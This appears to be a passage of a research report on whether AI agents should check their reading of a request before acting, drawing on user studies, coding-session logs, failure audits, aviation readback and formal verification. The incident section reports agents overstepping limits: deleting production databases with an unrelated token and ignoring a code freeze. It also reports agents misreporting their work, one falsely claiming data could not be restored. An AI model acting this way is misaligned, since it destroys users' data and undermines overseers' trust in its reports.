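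Kumar and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of review. They asked 24 regular spreadsheet users to do one task with a plan mode and another with an agent that started work immediately. The plan mode asked questions and then proposed at most seven steps, which the user could change before the agent edited the spreadsheet. Both modes ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the participants created a personal budget and a weekly schedule, and the others used large tables to choose a holiday and a film.

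| Average per task | Plan first | Act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Messages used to refine the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Requirements given in answer to questions | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Requirements given after seeing the plan | 0.7 | n/a |
| Requirements given after seeing the spreadsheet | 1.3 | 3.1 |

With planning, much of the discussion happened before the work began, but the whole process took longer and produced similar spreadsheets. Almost everyone was very satisfied with the result, 22 people with planning and 23 without. Most still preferred the plan mode, especially for creating something new, but those who gave many requirements at the start tended to prefer the agent that acted at once.

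The plan prompted few corrections, and only 10 of the 24 people changed the first version at all. People answered 88 of the 99 questions. They gave almost six times as many requirements in response to the questions as to the plan, though the questions came first and may have left less to add. Answering a question means making a specific decision, whereas a user can approve a plan without thinking about any particular part of it. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the questions steered people towards what the agent treated as important.

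When the agent acted at once, people came up with over four times as many requirements on seeing the finished spreadsheet as they did on seeing the plan in plan mode. This comparison is also rough, because people using plan mode had answered questions before they saw the plan. Still, it fits the earlier finding that people discover some of what they want only when they see an example, and a budget spreadsheet is easy to look over and change. The tasks had no right answers, so Kumar and colleagues could not measure whether people noticed errors.

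Some errors are hard to see in either a plan or a result. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people reviewed completed agent runs using either a chat log or a diagram of the workflow. One agent had read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but did not use them to filter out old reviews before adding more. The error was hard to detect from the final output, but the diagram showed that the two steps were not connected. A plan to "read the existing reviews and add the new ones" would probably have looked fine. A list of actions can also misstate what the agent did. Before their 48-person experiment on when to check, Zhou and colleagues watched people supervise agents. The most common agent error they observed was a mismatch between the action listed and the action taken.

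No one seems to have directly compared how well people catch the same misreading in a plan and in the finished work. An experiment could show one group the plan an agent made after misreading a task, show another group the result, and mix in tasks that the agent had read correctly. It would have to record how many people noticed the misreading, how many objected to correct plans or results, and how long they took. Giving participants a realistic goal would be harder. In the study by He and colleagues, participants checked plans against a request that someone else had written, which may have made them less attentive than people who needed the result themselves. Kumar and colleagues let people pursue their own goals, but then only the participants could say whether the agent had misread those goals.

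## Recorded sessions, failure audits and incidents

Records of ordinary use show how agents handle requests from people who bring their own work. They are also the best available guide to *m*, the share of tasks that an agent misreads, which largely determines whether a routine check is worthwhile. But nobody wrote down what each person wanted, so researchers have to infer misreadings from what the person typed next.

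### How often agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. A turn is the work the agent does from one user message until it stops. Anthropic had its model Claude read 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and sort them by reason. These were the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted it | Share of interruptions |
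|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
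| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% are plainly questions to clarify the request. Offering a choice of approaches can also expose a misreading, but only if the options differ on the point the agent misread.

These percentages do not measure how often the agent stopped. But Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. It acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

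As users gained experience, they let the agent act without any manual approval more often, from about 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. But they also interrupted it more often, from about 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced ones. Anthropic explains that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

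Watching an agent work can reveal that it has misread the task. A manager who sees "January" in a database query can stop the agent at once. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

In the public dataset *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them for clarification. The dataset contains coding sessions from developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the logs. By September 2026 it had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in 45.7%, while the agent asked for clarification in about 3%.

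Baumann and colleagues point out the discrepancy with Anthropic's results but do not resolve it. Differences between the users may explain some of it, because SWE-chat covers open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, whereas Anthropic sampled all interactive use of its product. The researchers may also have counted different things. Anthropic's list of stops includes requests for passwords and test results, which a stricter definition of clarification would leave out. The studies also cover different periods, since SWE-chat continues well into 2026. Anthropic's 13% and SWE-chat's 3% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of stops and the second is a share of turns.

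### Who decides what the task is

An agent may make many decisions for the user without asking. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model listed the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Anthropic defines planning decisions as decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. These are close to what we have called the reading, and the agent made roughly 30% of them itself. Choosing calendar quarters for the sales report would be one such decision. Users would probably have made many of the same choices, and the study did not measure how many they would have rejected.

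The agent also took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about 8 in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. When the agent takes more actions per turn, a misreading has more time to spread through the work before the user can respond.

Users who knew the subject got better results. Novices' sessions ended in verified success (success with evidence such as passing tests) 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at an intermediate level or above. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions, and precise directions leave less to misread. But it rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made the user look more expert.

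### Why pushback is not the same as misreading

Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if it corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. "I meant fiscal quarters" corrects a misreading. "The tests still fail" usually reports an execution error, and "Let's try the other layout" may mean the user has a new idea. Users who don't notice a mistake don't push back, as when a manager unknowingly sends the wrong report to the directors.

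Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted these complaints by type in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model extracted episodes in which a developer had corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of these episodes because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. An episode could have more than one label.

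| Problem | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
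| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

About a quarter of the episodes therefore involved a misreading. In 44% of those, the developer had left out something that mattered. One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate linked pages, and the agent built a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. Cases with such an omission, about 12% of all episodes, are the clearest opportunities for a clarifying question. The model's labels are less reliable for causes, where they matched the experts' labels 72% of the time, than for problems, where they matched 84% of the time.

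Broken constraints were more common than misreadings, and a restatement would often do little to prevent them. In 74% of the episodes with broken constraints, the agent had clearly received the instruction but didn't follow it, so it could have restated the instruction correctly and still broken it. A plan preview might help more. One developer asked for a minimal change to let a database column accept empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. A plan that listed the extra steps would have given the developer a chance to object.

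In 39% of the episodes in which the agent went beyond the request, it also misread what kind of request it had received. A common misreading was to treat a question about the code as permission to change it. A message such as "I will edit these three files" would be enough to alert a developer who only wanted an explanation.

These results give a rough estimate of *m*. The 16,118 episodes include about 4,300 misreadings, or 21 for every 100 sessions. Some sessions had several, so fewer than 21% of sessions contained one that the developer visibly objected to. Tang and colleagues found about 13 episodes of any kind per 100 turns in code editors and 5 on the command line, which implies roughly 4 misreadings per 100 turns in editors and 1 on the command line.

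Those rates make a check before every turn hard to justify. By the earlier model, when 4% of readings are wrong, a check that catches 80% of the misreadings does net harm once it spoils more than about 3% of the correct readings. The people who edited plans in the experiment by He and colleagues spoiled at least 7%. A check at the start of a large task is more likely to be worthwhile, because the agent has more to misread and more work depends on its reading.

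The true rate of misreading is probably higher, because Tang and colleagues could count only misreadings that the developer noticed and complained about in the conversation. They could not count cases where the developer fixed the code or gave up without complaining. Gaps in requests are certainly more common than these complaints, since the earlier annotation of 100 SWE-chat sessions found that 56% of first instructions omitted something the work later needed.

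In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost time or trust but the project suffered no damage. This weakens the case for checking first on everyday coding tasks, where a developer can often correct the agent after seeing what it has done. But of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% needed the developer to push back, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3%.

Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, tested how much it would help agents to know in advance what users would object to. They replayed 89 recorded sessions with a simulated user built from each recording. They told one agent to avoid the actions the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. Each replay's score was the share of the user's goals the agent met, adjusted for how many messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting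 a tie as half a win.

This is a modest advantage given how much the test favours that agent. Its instructions were written with hindsight, the other agent was told to repeat known mistakes, and a user with less to object to sends fewer messages, which raises the score. The simulated users also added noise by asking, in about half of the replays, for extra work that the real user had never requested. Restating the task or asking a question before work begins would give an agent much less information than these instructions did, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

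### What share of failures are misreadings

Another way to measure misreadings is to start with failed runs and look for the cause. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did this for 170 failed runs. Annotators read each run step by step, marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered, and assigned it to one of nine categories.

Two of the categories concern the user's request. In "intent–plan misalignment", the agent misinterprets the user's goal or constraints and makes the wrong plan. In "under-specified user intent", it lacks information it needs to finish. A third category, failure to adhere to instructions or a plan, covers cases where the agent had a correct plan but departed from it. The table shows these three and the most common category overall.

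| Setting | Failed runs | Misread the goal | Lacked information | Departed from instructions or plan | Misinterpreted a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 15.4% | 33.3% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 0% | 19.0% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 9.1% | 0% | 18.2% | 34.1% |
| Mixed tasks from two earlier datasets | 45 | 6.7% | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

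These percentages correspond to 13 runs in which the agent misread the goal and 21 in which it lacked information. Together they make up 20% of the failures, but that share ranges from 7% on the mixed tasks to 49% in customer service. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this range. The customer service agent had to find out what a simulated customer wanted, whereas the agents handling cloud incidents followed a written troubleshooting guide, which made the goal hard to misread.

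An agent can lack information without having misread anything, because it may know exactly what is missing but have no way to get it. Misinterpreted tool output, where the agent has the information but draws the wrong conclusion from it, caused 52 of the 170 failures. Confirming the agent's reading of the request with the user beforehand would not have prevented them.

A test on mobile phones produced a much higher figure. In *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 requests from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. Many requests described a problem but not what to do about it, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." The researchers ran 130 tasks on live apps with an agent called AutoGLM, which failed 63 of them. They attributed 36 of these failures (57.1%) to problems with intent or the limits of what the agent could do.

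That category combines two different problems. Sometimes the agent misread an indirect request as a question and answered it instead of operating the phone. At other times it kept searching for a function the app did not have, although it may have understood the request. Zhan and colleagues do not give separate counts, so we cannot tell from the 57.1% how many failures were misreadings.

They got better evidence by rewriting 100 of the requests as short, direct instructions and keeping everything else the same. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and another model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, went from 23 to 46. The clearer wording therefore removed a net 24 of AutoGLM's 63 failures, or 38%. Some of the gain had nothing to do with ambiguity, because AutoGLM also improved from 5 to 9 successes on the 18 requests the researchers had already classed as clear and explicit.

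None of these shares should be carried over to another setting. One reason is that the share depends on how often the agent makes other mistakes. In the earlier model, where every misread task fails, misreadings account for this share of all failures:

*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*e*).

If an agent misreads 10% of tasks and fails at half of the tasks it reads correctly, misreadings cause 18% of its failures. If a better model misreads tasks just as often but fails at only 5% of those it reads correctly, misreadings cause 69% of its failures. The customer service failures came from GPT-4o, an old model, so their causes are weak evidence of how a current agent would fail at the same work.

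The studies also differ in method. Barke and colleagues gave each failed run a single cause, while Tang and colleagues allowed several labels and counted complaints, many of them from sessions that may have ended well. AutoGLM received one request per task and had no conversation in which to clarify it. A developer deciding whether to check readings in a particular product would need to audit that product's failures and count its successful tasks, because the model uses the share of all tasks that the agent misreads.

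### Approval as a habit

People who use coding agents already confirm many actions. Claude Code traditionally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

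A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful person will approve 97% of them. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, but that does not explain why they refused the command less often as the prompts accumulated.

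Restating every request could have the same result. If an agent misreads only a few requests in a hundred, nearly every restatement will be correct, and users will learn to approve them without reading. Anthropic advises against rules that require people to approve every action, on the grounds that they cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the permission prompts. In the experiment by He and colleagues, by contrast, people who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the flawed ones. Real users are judging plans for their own projects, and they see far fewer plans than permission prompts.

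However, the 39% does not measure how many misreadings people catch. A user may reject a plan because it is too vague or because reading it gave them a better idea. Many users also choose when to use plan mode, and may use it for tasks where they expect to disagree with the agent. We would need to know how many rejected plans, and how many approved ones, were based on a misreading of the request.

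### Three incidents

Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues examined in recorded sessions caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system. In most of the 11, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. Individual incidents show in more detail where it would have helped if the agent had stated how it understood the task.

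Anthropic's internal log of incidents includes a clear misreading. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. Branches can exist on the user's computer and on a server shared by a team. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. The agent would have exposed the error if it had restated the task as "I will delete these branches from the shared server", but not if it had only said "I will clean up the old branches".

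In April 2026 an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. When its credentials did not work, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single API call to the hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live data and its recent backups.

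A restatement of the task at the start would almost certainly have looked fine, because the task was routine and the credential problem had not yet appeared. For the same reason, a plan would probably not have mentioned deleting anything. A check would have been useful just before the deletion, if the agent had stopped to say that it was about to delete a volume it believed belonged only to staging. Crane could then have refused without knowing whether that belief was true.

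Ji and colleagues treat the incident as a case of an underspecified instruction, because nothing in it confined the agent to the staging environment. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only. If so, it could have accepted an explicit instruction to stay in staging and still deleted the volume. The agent's explanation is weak evidence, since a model's account of its own mistake may be wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details for this reason. The Verge also reports that the company eventually recovered the data.

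In the third incident, the instructions were already clear. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent could have restated both rules correctly, and Lemkin would have confirmed them.

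The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he found that he could. He said later that he should have challenged the agent's claim. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode in which users could discuss work with the agent without risk to their code. He also announced better tools for restoring data and automatic separation of development and live databases. The separation protects the live data even when an agent understands an instruction and ignores it.

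## Readbacks, requirements reviews and machine-checked proofs

Some professions check whether people have understood their instructions as a separate step from checking their work. Pilots and hospital staff repeat critical messages aloud. Software engineers review requirements before anyone writes code. Mathematicians who use a computer to check a proof still have to read the statement being proved.

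### Readback in air traffic control

When a controller tells a pilot to climb to 9,000 feet, the pilot repeats the altitude and the controller listens for a mistake. This is called *readback*. If the pilot repeats the instruction wrongly and the controller does not correct it, the controller has made a *hearback error*. In the terms we used for agents, the pilot gives a stated reading and the controller checks it.

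Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, measured both kinds of error in the 1990s from recordings of radio traffic, including 49 hours of tape from control towers. Pilots made mistakes in at most 1% of readbacks, or about one an hour on each radio frequency, and controllers failed to correct about 40% of those mistakes. A later study of controllers who handle aircraft near airports found errors in 6% of readbacks, and the controllers failed to correct 92% of them. Uncorrected errors therefore occurred in at most 4 of every 1,000 readbacks in Cardosi's recordings and about 55 of every 1,000 in the later study. Differences in how the researchers counted errors may explain much of the gap.

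Even on Cardosi's more favourable figures, trained controllers caught only about 60% of readback mistakes. The resulting guidance warns both pilots and controllers that they may hear what they expect to hear. The sales manager who reads "Q1" and thinks of July has the same problem and hasn't been trained to catch such mistakes.

In 1998 Cardosi and colleagues published a study of incident reports that sorted the errors into three types. In the first, the pilot repeats the instruction wrongly and the controller misses it. In the second, the pilot does not read the instruction back. In the third, the controller gives the wrong instruction, for example by saying 9,000 feet instead of 8,000, and does not notice when the pilot correctly repeats 9,000. Readback gives the controller a second chance to catch this slip, but the readback matches what the controller said, so there is no discrepancy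 between the two to hear. People submit incident reports voluntarily, so the reports show how errors happen but not how often.

### Readback of laboratory results

Hospital laboratories telephone urgent results to wards and clinics, where the person who answers may write down the wrong number or patient. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004), Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues applied the aviation rule by asking recipients to repeat the message. They found 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%).

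That is one error for every 28 calls. Assuming, for illustration, that a readback takes 15 seconds, the laboratory spends about seven minutes for each error it corrects. An uncorrected error could lead to the wrong treatment. The study does not show what share of errors readback catches, because its count would leave out any mistake the caller also missed.

The US organisation that accredits hospitals included readback in its safety goals for 2004, according to Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO’s read-back requirement*. However, hospital incident reports describe staff who received a result but did not confirm it and the patient by reading them back.

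### Why readback suits short, standard messages

A laboratory result consists of a name, a test and a value. The caller has all three on a screen and only has to compare them with what the other person reads back. The check takes seconds, and the caller will seldom "correct" a readback that was right, so *f*, the share of correct readings that a check spoils in the earlier model of checking, is close to zero.

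Air traffic control also has a standard vocabulary, so an instruction to climb to 9,000 feet means the same thing to both people. A pilot who repeats the words has almost certainly understood them. Cardosi found more readback errors when an instruction contained more pieces of information.

An agent cannot mishear a typed request, so repeating the manager's words would not reveal a misunderstanding. To do that, the agent has to add something the manager did not type, such as the dates in the "Q1" example. The manager then has to judge whether the addition is right, which is harder than comparing two copies of the same message.

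Like laboratory results, the account numbers, amounts, dates, file paths and email recipients in a request have a fixed form, and the user can often check them against something in front of them. If an agent about to send a payment read back the amount and account number, the user might catch an error. An instruction such as "Make the report suitable for the directors" has no fixed form, and repeating it would not show the manager how the agent had understood it.

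### Whether late corrections cost more

Software engineers have long argued that requirements should be reviewed early, because an error in them is cheap to fix at the start of a project and very expensive by the end. A much-copied chart from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* shows the cost rising about a hundredfold on large projects before the software reaches the customer. The reasoning is that one changed sentence in a specification can force changes to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

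Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the origins of this belief. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work, which drew on large systems from the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. One later report listed nine sources for its cost figures, but four were fictitious examples and only Boehm's book had data from real projects. Yet when the researchers asked 16 software practitioners about eleven rules of thumb, the practitioners agreed most strongly with the one about the high cost of late requirements fixes.

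They then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each defect entered the product, when they removed it and how much time the work took. Fixing a defect in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing it soon after it arose.

The researchers set a high bar by counting a late fix as "very much more" difficult only if it took longer than the fixes in all earlier phases combined. If fixes took 10 minutes in design and 15 in coding, a fix in testing would have to take more than 25. But they report that in the overwhelming majority of their results, the time did not rise significantly at all.

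The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six or seven people and a median length of about two months. All used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work and then each other's after every phase. Two of the researchers worked for the institute that created the method. They argue that the method mainly records what a project does and would not remove such a large effect. But frequent reviews could well keep late fixes easy.

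A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the analysis stops before delivery, so it excludes cases where a customer finds that the finished product does the wrong thing. Of the 148 projects whose phases the paper lists, only 67 began with requirements, and the others began with design. About a quarter of all the fixes were to documentation. The study is therefore good evidence against a general law about defects, but weaker evidence about misread requirements. Some large projects may still follow the old rule. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 between fixes after delivery and early fixes, although nobody can now examine the underlying data.

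### Agents that redo work cheaply

Menzies and colleagues suggest that better tools have made it easier to change existing code, and agents take this much further. An agent can rebuild the sales report in minutes while the manager does something else. With the earlier model's figures, a one-minute check saved time overall only if a failure wasted more than about seven to nine minutes. A report on the wrong quarter may waste less time than that if the manager sees the mistake at once. A hundredfold multiplier from the 1970s is therefore not a good reason to make plan reviews compulsory.

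However, the study measured the work of removing defects, and much of the harm from a misreading lies elsewhere. An engineer could take a few minutes to correct the retry module that charges customers twice, but the shop would still have to refund the customers. Having an agent redo work cheaply also doesn't shorten the time a person needs to find the error. If the report were a large program, the manager might spend hours discovering that it needed redoing, even if the agent could then redo it overnight.

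### A proof and the statement it proves

In formal verification, a computer checks the result almost perfectly. Someone writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, which can express both mathematics and claims about programs. A person or an AI system then writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this work suits language models because it does no harm if they make things up, since the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

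The kernel cannot check whether the statement matches the intended meaning. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to getting the statement right as proofs become easier to produce. This is consistent with our earlier formula for the share of failures that are misreadings, in which misreadings account for every remaining failure when the execution error rate *e* falls to zero.

A formal specification can easily be too weak. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has nothing out of order. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program can still meet the specification by returning all zeros. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A computer can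 check a proof that a program meets any of these three specifications, including the two that are too weak.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. The input was the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The model translated the claim but declared *x* to be a natural number (a non-negative whole number). No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the false claim became a theorem that Lean would accept.

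The proof of that theorem would be correct, so to notice the change a reader would have to check in the statement what kind of number *x* is. FaithformBench reports silent changes of this sort in every specially trained translator tested, most often in the models that were best at translating correct statements.

### Documented mismatches

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, collect several cases in which AI-written formal descriptions were valid but didn't match what they were meant to describe. One agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematics. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another test, leading models described real software in TLA+, a language for modelling systems. Nearly all the descriptions were valid TLA+, but they scored only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When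 Claude had to model the data store Etcd, which uses a protocol called Raft, it produced a description that passed every check but was essentially copied from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd.

These figures may understate what the best systems can do. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes a Meta project from May 2026 that converted 26 textbooks into formal mathematics, but the conversions were full of errors. By November, independent experts were satisfied with much larger conversions by the company Axiom Math, including the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Established mathematics is a favourable case, though, because specialists have agreed for decades on the statements of the main theorems, while a company's retry module has no comparable literature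 to check against.

Sometimes the mismatch exists before anyone writes a formal statement. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124, which asks whether sums of powers of certain numbers can produce every sufficiently large whole number. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Paul Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and omitted a key condition in two of them. In the harder version, the sums cannot use the zeroth power, which is 1. Without that restriction, the problem follows from a known result, and Aristotle solved it within hours. Comparing the formal statement with either of those two papers would not have revealed the omission, because the papers themselves did not match what Erdős intended, just as the controller who says 9,000 means 8,000.

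People can also overstate what a correct proof shows. An announcement about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, referred to the "correctness" of the processor instructions it covered. In a review published by the Ethereum Foundation, the reviewers point out that the proofs established only *soundness*, which means that the system would not accept a wrong execution of those instructions but does not guarantee that it would accept every right one. The proofs also assumed that other parts of the system worked, including the connections between components.

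### How to test a formal statement

A person can test a statement without being able to follow its proof. One simple test is to look for a case in which all the assumptions hold. Anyone who looked for a natural number *x* with 3^*x* = 5 would soon have found that there is none, and so that the theorem was empty.

Examples can also show whether a specification is too weak. Shuvendu Lahiri, a Microsoft researcher, uses the term *intent formalization* for turning an informal request into a specification that a computer can check. He and his colleagues test whether a specification accepts known correct outputs and rejects outputs that someone has deliberately altered. For the list 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject both the empty list and 0, 0, 0. A specification that only requires ascending order fails this test because it accepts all three. In a 2024 study by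 Endres, Lahiri and colleagues, language models wrote conditions from descriptions in ordinary language, and these conditions caught 64 real bugs from the history of Java projects.

Someone who knows the intent has to supply the examples, since an agent's own examples would repeat its misreading. TiCoder, the tool that asks developers to accept or reject tests, comes from the same line of research.

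Another method is to have a computer prove that a new specification is equivalent to a trusted one. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems in Lean, evaluates AI models this way, but researchers have found bugs in the benchmark, and a faithful specification will fail the check if the trusted one is faulty. If the formal model can run as a program, Tolmach and Klaus recommend giving it and the original software the same inputs and comparing the outputs. This catches differences between the formal model and the code, but not errors they share.

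Using another language model as the judge is cheaper but less reliable. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, such judges missed a quarter of the failures in the faulty specifications.

Writing a precise statement can be useful even if nobody completes the proof. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes work on the Monad blockchain in which writing the formal model exposed a design bug before any code existed. Tolmach and Klaus report that the head of Claude Code had Claude formalise one of Anthropic's software packages and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. An ordinary restatement can leave a term such as "Q1" vague, but a formal one must define it, and someone can then dispute the definition.

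### Bugs in verified systems

People need to check more than the formal statement, because a proof about software also rests on assumptions about everything around the software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues studied the consequences in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) by reviewing and testing three systems that ran across several computers and had machine-checked proofs of correctness.

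They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system and the network, where the developers had made mistaken assumptions about how files or messages behave. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. One of the specifications was too weak to ensure that the system carried out each request exactly once, the same requirement that the retry module broke.

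This is a small sample of research systems. The proofs worked as intended, and finding no protocol bugs is a good result for verification. But people who read only the top-level theorem would have missed most of the bugs, because 11 of the 16 came from assumptions the theorem relies on.

### What people had to read in recent proofs

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, argues in a set of slides that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write, and that people need to be able to read it. Recent projects differ widely in how much people have to read.

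| Project | Material that a computer or specialist can check | What someone must still compare with the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | A one-line statement and its definitions |
| Ten OpenAI results, August 2026 | 249 pages, with a Lean proof for each result | The formal statement of each result and its definitions |
| 123 software libraries | About 180 million lines of proof | A no-crash property, a model of the computer, and the tests that define each case |
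| Signal's encryption software | About 6.5 million lines of Lean | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules |

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the easiest to judge. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely on its own. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A mathematician can compare that sentence with the Lean version in a few minutes. The word "positive" still needs checking, because 0 counts as a natural number in Lean. If the formal statement allowed *a* to be 0, it would be false, since 0ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *b*ⁿ.

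The proofs for the software libraries are much longer, though the claim they establish is modest. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash.

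This spared people from writing a new specification for every library, but they still need to know what the general property covers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes this property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmers wrote into the code). The guarantee holds for 239 entry points, in a model of one type of processor running Linux. A reader would have to look at the fuzz test to see which parts of a library each entry point uses.

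Almost everyone wants software that does not crash, so there is little room to misread the intent. But this property leaves out most of what people want from a library. For example, an image library could turn every picture upside down without crashing. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published standard. This guarantees more, but someone has to check that the formal version of the standard matches the published one.

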